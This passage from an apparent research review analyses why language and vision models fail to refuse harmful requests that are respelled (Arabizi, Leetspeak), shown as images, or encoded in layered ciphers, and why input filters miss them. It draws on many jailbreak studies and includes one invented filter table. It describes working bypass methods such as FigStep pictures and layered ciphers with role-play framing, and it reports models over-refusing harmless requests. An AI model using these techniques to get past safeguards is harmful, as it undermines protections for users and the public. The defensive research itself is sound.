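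The results on Arabizi are much less convincing, because average refusals rose by only about three points. Qwen3-4B, the clearest example of a model that can identify Arabizi requests, went from 6% refusals to none. Its written decodings had an average similarity of only 0.62 to the correct Arabic. Picking a meaning from a list is easier than writing it out, and a model can get the gist of a request but miss the word that makes it harmful. Bin Safi reports that when this happened, the models answered the harmless misreading. Many failures on Arabizi therefore seem to occur because the models can't read the text well enough, even when asked to.

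*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between understanding a message and using what it says, this time with harmless medical messages. The researchers asked models to judge whether WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn babies described an emergency. Qwen3-80B scored 78.2 out of 100 on messages in Indian scripts and 70.5 on romanized ones. Its score on the romanized messages rose to 78.0 when GPT-4o first rewrote them in their native scripts.

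Khullar and colleagues then had a judge read another model's written reasoning to see whether its errors came from misunderstanding. Misunderstanding explained 27% of the errors for romanized Hindi and 74% for Telugu. So a model can understand a romanized message and still handle it badly, even when refusal isn't involved. This suggests that respelling makes models worse in general at using what they understand.

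Decoding first can also make detection worse. When GPT-4o had to rewrite every romanized message and reason about it before judging it, the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%.

### Removing the refusal direction

Some models refused many respelled requests, and Bin Safi tested whether those refusals depended on the same internal direction as ordinary refusals. The test computes a refusal direction from requests in the usual script, then removes it while the model answers respelled requests it had refused. If the refusals disappear, they depended on that direction. The engagement figures in the table are for all 200 requests.

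| Model and respelling | Engagement (%) | Refusals tested | Refusals that became compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Arabizi | 52 | 17 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Arabizi | 56 | 29 | 72 |
| Gemma-3-27B, Arabizi | 88 | 38 | 45 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Leetspeak | 90 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Leetspeak | 88 | 46 | 0 |

Removing a random direction of the same length undid none of the refusals. Bin Safi concludes that when a model reads little of a respelling, its refusals come from the ordinary mechanism, which most requests never reach. If the model reads the respelling well, its refusals depend largely on something else. In that case, teaching it to read better wouldn't help much, and it may need safety training in the new spelling.

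The evidence for a second regime is weak. The low-reading cases are all in Arabizi and the high-reading ones are all in Leetspeak, so the difference could come from the respelling rather than from how well the models read it. Gemma-3-27B is also hard to assign to either regime. It engaged with 88% of the Arabizi requests, the same share as Llama-3.2-3B in Leetspeak, yet the direction still controlled nearly half of its refusals.

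The figures for Gemma-2-9B, 100% on Arabizi and 29% on Leetspeak, come from removing different directions. Bin Safi removed the Arabic direction for Arabizi and the English one for Leetspeak. In a control experiment on plain English requests, removing the English direction undid only 26% of this model's refusals according to a language-model judge, while removing the Arabic direction undid 71%. The English direction may simply be less effective at undoing refusals. Scoring replies by their wording instead gives 93.5% for plain English and 25.5% for Leetspeak. Whether Leetspeak refusals really work differently in this model depends on which scoring method is right.

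The drop is clearer in Llama-3.2-3B, where removing the English direction undid 22% to 30% of refusals in English and at most 2% in Leetspeak. But the model may not have read the Leetspeak. All of its engagement was refusals, and its decodings of Leetspeak were among the least accurate in the study. It could have been refusing anything that looked encoded, as Llama-3.1-8B did with look-alike characters. Sending it harmless requests in Leetspeak would show whether it was.

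### Inside the model

Bin Safi also used activation patching to look for the point inside the model where a respelled request fails to trigger a refusal. This method copies the activation at the last token of the original request into the model while it processes the respelled one. If that position carried the meaning of the particular request, a copy from the same request should restore refusals better than a copy from an unrelated harmful request.

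Under a rule set in advance, an advantage of at least 25 points would confirm this and one below 10 would reject it. At the layer where the matched copy worked best, the advantage was below 10 points in 27 of 30 combinations and never reached 25. The unrelated request restored refusals about as well as the matched copy did. This may be because the end of the prompt mostly encodes whether the model will refuse, as Zhao and colleagues found. The test therefore can't show where the model's reading of the request failed.

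Patching was the only analysis planned before the data came in. The others, including the division into two regimes, are post hoc and need to be repeated on new requests and models.

A comparison of internal features somewhat supports the explanation that models fail to read the input. Bin Safi broke activations down into thousands of features and compared the 100 strongest for each pair of texts. Paraphrases in one script shared 59% to 77% of them, while a request and its respelling shared 21% to 54%. Respelling changed the features of harmless requests as much as those of harmful ones, as one would expect if it disrupts reading in general.

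### Models that read the respelling well

The tested models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may fail differently. Gemma-3-27B, the largest, refused the most Arabizi requests, but it also gave specific harmful content most often, in 4% of its replies. Bin Safi suggests that as models read respelled text more fluently, they may move from off-topic replies to real safety failures.

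Other studies suggest that larger models read such text better. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b understood 96% of a set of derogatory Bangla expressions in Latin letters but only 79% in Bangla script. Nawal and colleagues examined non-harmful answers to translated requests. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 23% to 61% of these answers were real refusals, depending on the language. In commercial models, 66% to 92% were, so misreadings and failed answers were much less common.

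The best evidence about larger models and romanized requests comes from Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*. They sent six models the same prompts in Bangla script and in automatically romanized Bangla. Some prompts were offensive but did not ask for harmful help, so the right response was a useful or safe reply. These prompts roughly test whether a model still understood the text. All figures are percentages.

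| Model | Complied with harmful requests: Bangla script | Complied: romanized | Replied well to offensive prompts: Bangla script | Replied well: romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 53.0 | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 76.4 | 73.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3 | 41.1 | 80.3 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2 | 40.5 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| Command A+ | 32.0 | 17.8 | 71.0 | 25.2 |
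| TigerLLM | 39.8 | 21.9 | 75.8 | 32.8 |

The first four models handled the offensive prompts about as well in either script, but romanization made them 3 to 9 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests. Command A+ and TigerLLM apparently stopped understanding much of the text and complied less. Their decreases outweighed the other models' increases, so average compliance across all six fell slightly, from 35.8% to 34.0%. The increases are modest, and no one checked the romanized text by hand, but the missing-training explanation predicts such increases for models that can read the format.

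Kabir and colleagues also found that training on Bangla script carried over poorly to romanized prompts. They trained a small classifier to label harmful prompts, starting from a model whose pretraining had included romanized text. After training on Bangla script alone, it scored 87.2 out of 100 on that script and 39.4 on romanized prompts. The romanized score rose to 84.4 when they added romanized examples and prompts that mixed in words from other languages.

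Results from a classifier may not apply to a chat model, and Bin Safi did not train any model on a respelling. A researcher could test whether models that read Arabizi fluently still need safety training in it by adapting Wolf and colleagues' experiment on re-split tokens. The researcher would train one copy of a model on harmless Arabizi requests alone and another on both harmless and harmful ones.

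## Requests shown as images

A user can also send a request as a picture of plain English text, without respelling it. Models read printed words far better than words drawn in keyboard characters, so misreading is less likely to be why a model fails to refuse. But models process pictures differently from typed text, and safety training may not have covered requests sent as pictures.

A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, usually has three parts. An image encoder converts the picture into a series of vectors, a connector translates these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for text tokens, and the language model processes them alongside the typed text to write a reply. Developers usually build the system around an existing language model, as *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) explains. That language model has already learned to refuse harmful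 text, but the developers may never have trained the assembled system to refuse harmful images. Other attacks add computed pixel noise that steers the model without showing a readable request, so they are not format changes.

### The same words typed and shown

Gong and colleagues tested six open models on 500 harmful questions. They reworded each question as an unfinished list, put it in a picture, and added a harmless typed instruction to complete the list. People judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful if any of five attempts produced a forbidden answer. The average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when the original questions were typed.

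That comparison changes the wording as well as the format. A smaller experiment with 50 questions separates the two. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Version | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Original question, in a picture | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| Reworded request, typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Reworded request, in a picture | 92 | 90 | 82 |

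Showing the original question as a picture had little effect on the attack or even weakened it. Showing the reworded request as a picture instead of text raised the success rate by 32 to 82 points. The largest increase, for CogVLM, is misleading because the model handled prompts without a picture poorly, often replying that the image did not mention the subject. The attack's low success rate on typed requests therefore came partly from CogVLM's failure to understand them, and not from good safety training.

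Gong and colleagues did not ask the models to transcribe the pictures. They inferred from the answers that the models could read them, which is reasonable for the successful attacks but not for the failures. One version of MiniGPT-4 often gave meaningless replies. A separate text-recognition program detected the text in 89% of the pictures, but this does not show how well the models could read it.

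### A shift towards "safe"

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, looked for the failure in the internal activations of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. For each request with an image, they made a text-only version by replacing the image with the model's own caption. Probes distinguished safe from unsafe requests about 90% of the time in the text-only versions and about 65% of the time with images, where guessing would score about 50%. A probe trained on the text-only versions labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests with images as safe.

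Poor reading could also make it hard for a probe to distinguish safe images from unsafe ones. But the models wrote the captions themselves, so they could evidently describe much of the harmful content when asked. The harm signal was weaker when they processed the image directly.

The researchers call this "safety perception distortion" and built a repair, ShiftDC, to undo it. Let s be the difference-of-means direction from unsafe to safe text, not scaled to length 1. For each request, let m be the activation with the image minus the activation with the caption. The repair removes the part of m that lies along s:

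x_repaired = x_image − (m·s / ‖s‖²) s

Taking the dot product of both sides with s gives x_repaired·s = x_image·s − m·s = x_caption·s. The repaired activation therefore has the same safety score as the caption version and keeps the rest of the information from the image. If the model misread the image and left the harm out of its caption, the caption's score would not reflect the harm, so the repair would not help.

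The repair cut LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate from 69.3% to 39.7% on pictures of harmful text from a standard benchmark, below the 49.2% for typed requests. On FigStep's pictures, the rate fell from 62.4% to 8.5%. These results suggest that the captions usually included the harmful content and that the shift helped to prevent refusals. The exact rates are less reliable, because Zou and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

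### What a blank image does

Zou and colleagues found that even blank images moved activations towards "safe". In newer models, a blank image can make refusal either more or less likely. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to typed requests and tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off. In ten of the resulting 22 settings, the model became clearly more likely to refuse, and in seven it became clearly less likely.

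The study used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky. This let the researchers separate how well a model distinguishes the two kinds from how readily it refuses. If H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests refused, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

For one version of LLaVA-1.5, the blank image lowered H from 0.618 to 0.293 and F from 0.209 to 0.048. Separation hardly changed, going from 0.30 + 0.81 = 1.11 to −0.55 + 1.67 = 1.12, while the threshold rose from 0.26 to 1.11. By this measure, the model had become less willing to refuse but no less able to recognise harm, even though the harm gap fell from 41 to 24 points. Separation fell clearly in eight of the 22 settings.

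For most models, the researchers also placed the image after the request. A language model processes its input from left to right, so an image in that position can't affect how the model reads the request. Refusals still changed, so this part of the effect comes from the decision to refuse. But these requests were typed, so the experiment doesn't show how well models read requests inside images.

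### Turning the image into text

If a model can read a harmful picture but its safety training works only on text, converting the picture to text should bring refusals back. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces ECSO, a defence that makes this conversion. The model answers normally, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If so, it describes the image in words and answers again using the description instead of the image.

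The defence also tests why the jailbreak works, much like asking a model to decode respelled text before answering. The same model describes the picture and then answers from its description, so a refusal shows that it could extract the harmful content and that its safety training still worked. If the model had misread the picture, its description would usually be wrong too. With the defence, the share of harmless replies from LLaVA-1.5 to pictures of harmful text rose from 48% to 90%.

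But the final prompt also tells the model to answer in a harmless and ethical way, which could produce refusals by itself. To test this, Gou and colleagues kept the image visible alongside the description. On a benchmark that pairs harmful typed requests with harmless images, 85.6% of replies were harmless with the image and 91.8% without it. The full defence raised that share by 71 points, so removing the image accounted for little of the gain. They report a larger difference on a benchmark where the harmful content is in the image, which is the case this section covers.

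A later experiment gives more reason to take the extra instruction seriously. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent five commercial models typed harmful requests disguised as code or formal logic, with and without an unrelated image. Without a defence, adding the image changed the attack success rate by between −9 and +1 percentage points. The ECSO defence did almost nothing for requests without an image, but with the image it cut the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 83% to 10%.

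A blank image worked about as well. The researchers hypothesise that defences of this kind run their second check only when an image is present. The effect also appeared in three open models that had no outside filter. In all these cases, the image contained no harmful request to convert into text, so the recovery must have come from another part of the procedure, perhaps the instruction to answer ethically. Gou and colleagues' main result therefore can't by itself show that converting images to text restores refusals. Their comparison with the image left visible is better evidence.

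The decoy image also made models refuse harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 3% of plain harmless requests without the image and 62% with it. Adding the image only when a detector flagged the text as encoded avoided these extra refusals, but the detector flagged only 12% to 16% of the requests disguised as logic.

### Reading and refusing the same pictures

The most direct evidence comes from testing reading and refusal on the same pictures. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 770 harmful requests as pictures of varying clarity and asked the models to transcribe them. When the text was illegible, the models could neither read it nor give harmful answers. Attacks succeeded most often when the text was degraded but still readable, and less often when it was clear. The table gives percentages, and its picture results are for the clarity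 at which attacks worked best on each model.

| Model | Attack success: typed | Attack success: degraded picture | Characters read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 43 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 | 33 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 | 58 | 98 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31 | 67 | 97 |

Partial reading would produce this pattern, and it is possible at 92% accuracy per character, because a model with independent errors would read an eight-letter word perfectly only about half the time. The averages don't show whether the models misread the harmful words in the requests they answered.

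Song and colleagues propose instead that deciphering the text delays the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Probes trained on typed text detected harm in the early layers when the pictures were clear, but only in deeper layers when they were degraded. When a prompt told Qwen3-VL to transcribe the text, judge its safety and then respond, refusing anything harmful, the attack success rate fell from 67% to 4%. The model could therefore read most of these requests well enough to refuse them when told to.

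All the requests in the table used a role-play prompt. Without it, the success rate on Qwen3-VL was 0% for typed requests, 3% for clear pictures and 12% for degraded ones. Degrading the pictures still had an effect, but most of the 67% depended on combining it with role-play.

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found no such peak. They tested four models on 1,000 prompts that already contained jailbreaks. The success rate rose as the text became large enough to read, then levelled off, and heavy blurring reduced it. Typed prompts succeeded more often than pictures on GPT-4o (36% compared with 8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (47% compared with 22%). Some of these jailbreaks depend on exact strings of odd characters, which models may misread in a picture. The study didn't measure transcription, so it can't settle the disagreement.

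*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) comes closest to counting the two kinds of failure, using pictured hazards with no written request. It asked three models a question about what each image showed and, separately, whether the situation was safe. The models answered the perception question correctly for 48 to 51 of 60 image pairs but judged safety correctly for only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where they wrongly called an unsafe image safe, they had answered the perception question correctly, so about four-fifths of these errors came after perception. However, judging whether a situation is safe is different from refusing a request, and the perception question may have directed the models to details they would otherwise have overlooked.

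### Recent models

Current open models often refuse harmful requests written in images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful requests typed without an image, written in an image, and depicted as a scene. Both kinds of image came with the same neutral typed instruction. The table gives the percentage of requests refused by six of the ten models.

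| Model | Typed request | Text in an image | Harmful scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

All ten models refused written requests more often than harmful scenes. The researchers also found that removing a small set of neurons from each model, 88 on average, reduced refusals of both typed and pictured requests. They infer that once a model has read the text in an image, it largely uses the refusal mechanism it learned from typed text. If so, reading the image better should help the model refuse.

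Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the typed text and not the image, but the blank-image experiment contradicts this. The results conflict less than the conclusions do. Most of the models Li and colleagues tested refused over 90% of the harmful typed requests, so an image could not raise the rate much, and their comparison did not include harmless requests that sound risky.

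Some models are still much easier to jailbreak when harmful requests are shown as images. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave three open reasoning models 100 FigStep requests along with a written safety reminder. Showing the requests as images raised the attack success rate from 0% to 51.5% on LLaVA-CoT, from 2% to 21% on MiMo-VL and from 25.3% to 39.2% on R1-OneVision.

Zhang and colleagues' decoy study suggests that developers of commercial models have largely fixed the weakness to simple pictures of text. In its tests without a defence, putting an encoded request in an image never raised the success rate. For one encoding on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 54% as text to 34% as an image. Adding a defensive prompt cut the text rate to 4% but barely changed the image rate, which was 33%. All these requests were already encoded, so the results are only indirect evidence about plain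 English in a picture.

Models still misread some unusual images. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, overlaid sharply outlined words on softly shaded ones. People could read both, but most of the six recent commercial models tested almost never read all of the shaded text at full resolution. Errors are rare with ordinary printed text. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), ten models correctly copied 906 of 914 email addresses from images of pages.

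These studies don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which probably read ordinary print at least as well as the models tested. If one of these newer models answers a harmful request shown in a clear picture, misreading is unlikely to be the cause. If the picture is blurred or layered, a transcription test on the same image is still needed to check whether the model can read it.

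## Models that reason about a request before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they reply. There they can decode a disguised request into plain English, which their safety training covers well. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 failed on Base64 requests mostly when the user also demanded a reply in Base64. That demand should make less difference with a reasoning model, which can first write the request out in plain English even if it must reply in Base64.

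### Teaching a model the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1, an early reasoning model, to apply safety rules in its chain of thought. OpenAI taught o1 the text of the rules, whereas in ordinary safety training a model has to infer them from example requests and replies. The company started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and gave it the relevant rules alongside each request, so that its reasoning cited them. A judge model, which was also given the rules, filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the reasoning model on the remaining requests, reasoning and replies, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the judge also helped score the model's replies.

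In OpenAI's published example, a user changes the format of a harmful request by writing it in ROT13. The user asks how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them, and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request into English, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. GPT-4's replies to ROT13 requests in 2023 were mostly unclear, so o1 had to get better at reading the cipher as well as at applying the rules.

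The reasoning also includes the sentence "The user is effectively tricking me." The model treated the disguise itself as evidence against the request, and a model that reasons this way might refuse harmless encoded requests too. OpenAI did test o1 on harmless requests, from a benchmark called XSTest. o1 combined resisting jailbreaks and answering these requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. But XSTest's requests are in ordinary English, so they don't test whether o1 refuses harmless encoded requests.

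OpenAI reports that the method generalizes strongly to safety scenarios unlike those in training. For format changes, the most informative test is to train a model to reason about plain English requests only, then give it encoded and translated ones. If it refuses the harmful ones, safety training has carried over to forms it never included, which would be evidence against the idea that refusal depends on the written form. The test can't show how the training carried over, because the reasoning might have helped the model read the request, recognise the harm or apply the rule.

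Training on safety reasoning has also helped open models. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained a Mixtral and a Qwen model on such reasoning, without any jailbreak examples. Both had handled jailbreaks poorly, but after training they responded safely to 94% and 95% of them. One possible reason, given in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, is that ordinary refusal training teaches superficial shortcuts. That would also explain why Peng and colleagues' models learned to refuse one letter code but not the next. The benefit may transfer less well between languages. In a small experiment described in BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, safety reasoning written only in English carried over less well than translated reasoning.

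### Reasoning when reading is easy

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison, since users can switch their reasoning on and off. Researchers have mostly used this switch to study harmful requests in general rather than encoded ones, so their results suggest what reasoning does when the model has little trouble reading the request.

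In most of these tests, reasoning made the models less safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that switching reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested. The largest rise was from 31.7% to 40.8%, in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The smallest, from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, could be chance. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used 2,000 harmful requests from a jailbreak collection, and the rate for the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 30.9% to 41.5%. *SafeRBench* (2025), however, found that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and only the smallest and largest ones riskier.

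Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave four open reasoning models about 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,900 harmless ones, and sampled 32 replies to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. For 70% to 97% of the prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, reasoning did not change whether most replies answered or refused. No model improved on both types. With reasoning, three became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless prompts, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both.

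A probe on the first token of the chain of thought predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. When the researchers held the first fifth of the reasoning fixed, the outcome rarely changed. So at least for requests in plain English, much of the apparent deliberation seems to come after the model has decided. If a request is in a cipher that the model can decode only by writing it out, the request's content can't influence the decision that early.

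These results make it unlikely that reasoning alone protects a model. According to *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), training a model to reason about harmless technical problems can weaken its refusals, and adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data restores them. If reasoning made a model like Qwen3 refuse more encoded requests, the likelier cause would be that the model read them better, because reasoning doesn't generally make it refuse more requests in plain English.

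OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which had learned to reason about safety rules, resisted jailbreaks better when they reasoned for longer. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long the models reasoned, without training them against the attacks. They tried 35 published jailbreaks on each of 60 harmful requests and averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the replies. Safety on this measure rose almost steadily with more reasoning. The score pools all the jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how the models handled encoded requests.

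Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning-time settings it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three in between. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other settings, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest.

In some tests, more reasoning helped the attacker at first. One attack tried to make the model answer a mathematics problem with seven times the correct result. The attack failed when the model reasoned very little, apparently because the model couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. The success rate rose as the model reasoned for longer, then fell towards zero. A difficult cipher could produce the same pattern.

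### Encoded requests with reasoning on and off

Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Three Minds, One Legend*, ran the most direct comparison. They sent Claude 3.7 Sonnet harmful requests encoded with one to six layers of ciphers, with reasoning on and off, and measured how often the model recovered the original request and how often the attack succeeded.

With and without reasoning, Claude recovered fewer requests as the number of layers increased, while attack success rose and then fell. Attack success peaked at two layers without reasoning and at three layers with it, and the peak with reasoning was higher, at over 65%. Reasoning seemed to help Claude resist single-layer requests, but with two or more layers the attack succeeded more often when reasoning was on.

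Reasoning can reduce one risk and create another in the same model. A single cipher is easy to decode, and Claude could apply its safety training to the result. With more layers, reasoning probably let Claude work through requests it would otherwise have garbled, and it often answered them. If failure to read the input were the only problem, Claude should have refused more often with reasoning, which helps it read. But the averages don't show whether Claude had fully decoded the requests it answered, so it may have missed the words that made them harmful. The attack also adds a fictional framing meant to override the model's safety instructions, and the comparison includes no harmless requests.

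The study also compared three reasoning models on simpler attacks. The table gives the attacks' success rates as percentages. The attack in the first row leaves the request in English and adds a computed string of text.

| Attack | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English with an added string | 2.4 | 0.8 | 39.2 |
| Base64 | 0 | 0 | 52.8 |
| ROT13 | 3.2 | 0 | 45.6 |
| Leetspeak | 3.2 | 0 | 44.0 |
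| Caesar cipher | 7.2 | 0.8 | 54.4 |
| Layered ciphers, chosen by a search | 80.8 | 85.6 | 100 |

All three models reason before answering, but single ciphers almost never worked on Claude and worked about half the time on DeepSeek-R1. Differences in safety training probably explain the gap. DeepSeek-R1 was also easy to jailbreak in plain English, so the encoding may have added only 5 to 15 percentage points to the success rate. The last row doesn't measure risk per attempt as the others do, because the search keeps trying new combinations until one works.

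More recent models can decode much more. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., Anthropic, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Extended reasoning also substantially increased the share of jailbreaks that hardly affected accuracy.

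This experiment measures how well models perform under a jailbreak, not whether they refuse, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would answer harmful requests in those ciphers. It does show that a model's difficulty reading the input offers less and less protection against jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable.

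### Safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer

Reasoning models often reason in English even when the user writes in another language, so in effect they translate the request before answering. If poor reading or weak reasoning caused the failures, giving the model the reasoning it had produced for the English version should fix them. In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. They left each harmful request in its original language, swapped in the reasoning from its English version, and let the model write the answer.

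After the swap, the average attack success rate across six languages went from 16.09% to 16.03% on Qwen and from 8.41% to 7.99% on Gemma. In Nepali, where Qwen was least safe, its rate went from 27.62% to 27.94%. The models are safer when the request is in English, so the same reasoning led to different outcomes depending on the language of the conversation.

The researchers also counted cases in which a judge rated the reasoning safe but the answer unsafe. For Qwen, these were 0.24% of replies in English and 6.67% in Nepali on the same benchmark. If the two measures are comparable, such cases account for only about a quarter of Qwen's Nepali failures, and in the rest the reasoning had also gone wrong. But the failures remained when the swap replaced that reasoning. This fits a failure to act on recognised harm better than a failure to read the input. The models may have learned to refuse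 mainly in English, and supplying an English judgement was not enough to make them refuse in Nepali.

The study's fix supports this interpretation. It rewards a model when its answer matches the safety of its own reasoning, and changes only parameters that seem to carry information from the reasoning to the answer. Attacks then succeeded less often, including in languages left out of the training, and the models still rarely refused harmless requests. The training used no human-written refusals, so the models already had much of the safety knowledge they needed.

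### Separating decoding from deliberation

When reasoning makes a model refuse an encoded request, it may do so because the model writes the request in plain English, thinks about the rules, or does both. A researcher could separate these effects by taking one model whose reasoning can be turned on and off and testing it on the same encoded requests under five conditions.

| Text the model receives | Reasoning | What more refusals of harmful requests would suggest |
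|---|---|---|
| Encoded request | Off | Starting point for comparison |
| Encoded request and correct plain text | Off | Plain text is enough without deliberation |
| Encoded request | Discusses the rules but never writes the request out | The model had read the request and needed help applying the rules |
| Encoded request and correct plain text | On | Deliberation adds something once reading is solved, if refusals exceed those in the second row |
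| Encoded request | On, as usual | Combined effect of decoding and deliberation |

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Bin Safi gave models their own decodings, which could contain errors. Zhang and colleagues swapped in full English reasoning, so their experiment combined decoding with deliberation.

The third condition is the hardest to set up, because a model might decode the request internally without writing it down. The researcher could write the reasoning for the model, then use a multiple-choice reading test to check which requests it can identify without written decoding. The researcher could also apply the probe from Ri and colleagues at the start of the reasoning. If the probe predicted refusals even for a cipher that the model can't read without writing out the decoding, the model would have to be reacting to how the text looks.

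The second condition alone can't show whether the cause is missing safety training or poor reading, so the researcher would also need to sort the replies from the first condition. All five conditions also need matched harmless requests, to check whether reasoning only makes the model more likely to refuse any coded request.

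## Filters that read less than the model they guard

A reasoning model can spend time working out what a disguised request means, but the filter in front of it usually has to classify the request in a fraction of a second and with a fraction of the compute. Filter evasion occurs when the filter passes a text that the model, or a tool the model uses, can still interpret. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, suggest that training is one cause, since a filter and the model it guards may have learned from different data.

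The mismatch affects commercial products. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports an attack that got harmful requests past the safeguards of four major chat services. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that encrypted text got past the safeguards of Grok and Gemini in August 2026.

### Four kinds of filter

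A keyword list blocks any text that contains a listed word or pattern. It takes little compute and is predictable, but changing a single letter can defeat it unless the list also includes that spelling.

A small input classifier learns from examples which words tend to appear in harmful requests. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, built one that first normalises the text by rewriting variants in a standard form. It then weights each term by how often it occurs in the text and how rare it is elsewhere, and adds up the evidence from all the terms. The filter classified 93.4% of new examples correctly and let through 96.5% of the harmless ones. Those figures are for the whole filter, so they don't show how much the normalisation helped.

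A language-model judge, such as Llama Guard, is a model trained or instructed to label text as safe or unsafe. It can follow paraphrases, foreign languages and perhaps some codes, but it is usually much smaller than the model it guards.

An output classifier checks the reply instead of the request. This helped Llama Guard in Maskey and colleagues' cipher tests because GPT-4o's output was in plain English. The advantage disappears if the user also gets the model to reply in cipher.

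Unusual token splits don't help against any filter that receives plain text, because the filter splits the text again in its own way.

### Testing a filter with three forms of a request

To find out why a filter missed a request, a tester can send the filter the original, the changed version and a correctly decoded version. Decoding Base64 gives back the original exactly, but decoding a translation or a picture produces a new English text, which the tester can use to check whether the harmful meaning survived the change. The tester does the same with matched harmless requests. Here are invented results for three filters.

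| Blocked, out of 100 | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: original | 90 | 6 | 90 |
| Harmful: changed | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| Harmful: decoded | 88 | 6 | 89 |
| Harmless: original | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Harmless: changed | 5 | 4 | 93 |
| Harmless: decoded | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Filter A blocks harmful requests in plain English but not in the changed format, which points to a failure to read. Decoding the text before it reaches the filter would fix most of the problem. Filter B blocks almost nothing in any form. Decoding wouldn't help there, because the filter's policy probably doesn't cover this kind of harm. For example, a filter for weapons questions might be receiving requests about fraud. Filter C has the best score on harmful requests in the changed format, but it also blocks 93% of the harmless ones because it reacts to the format.

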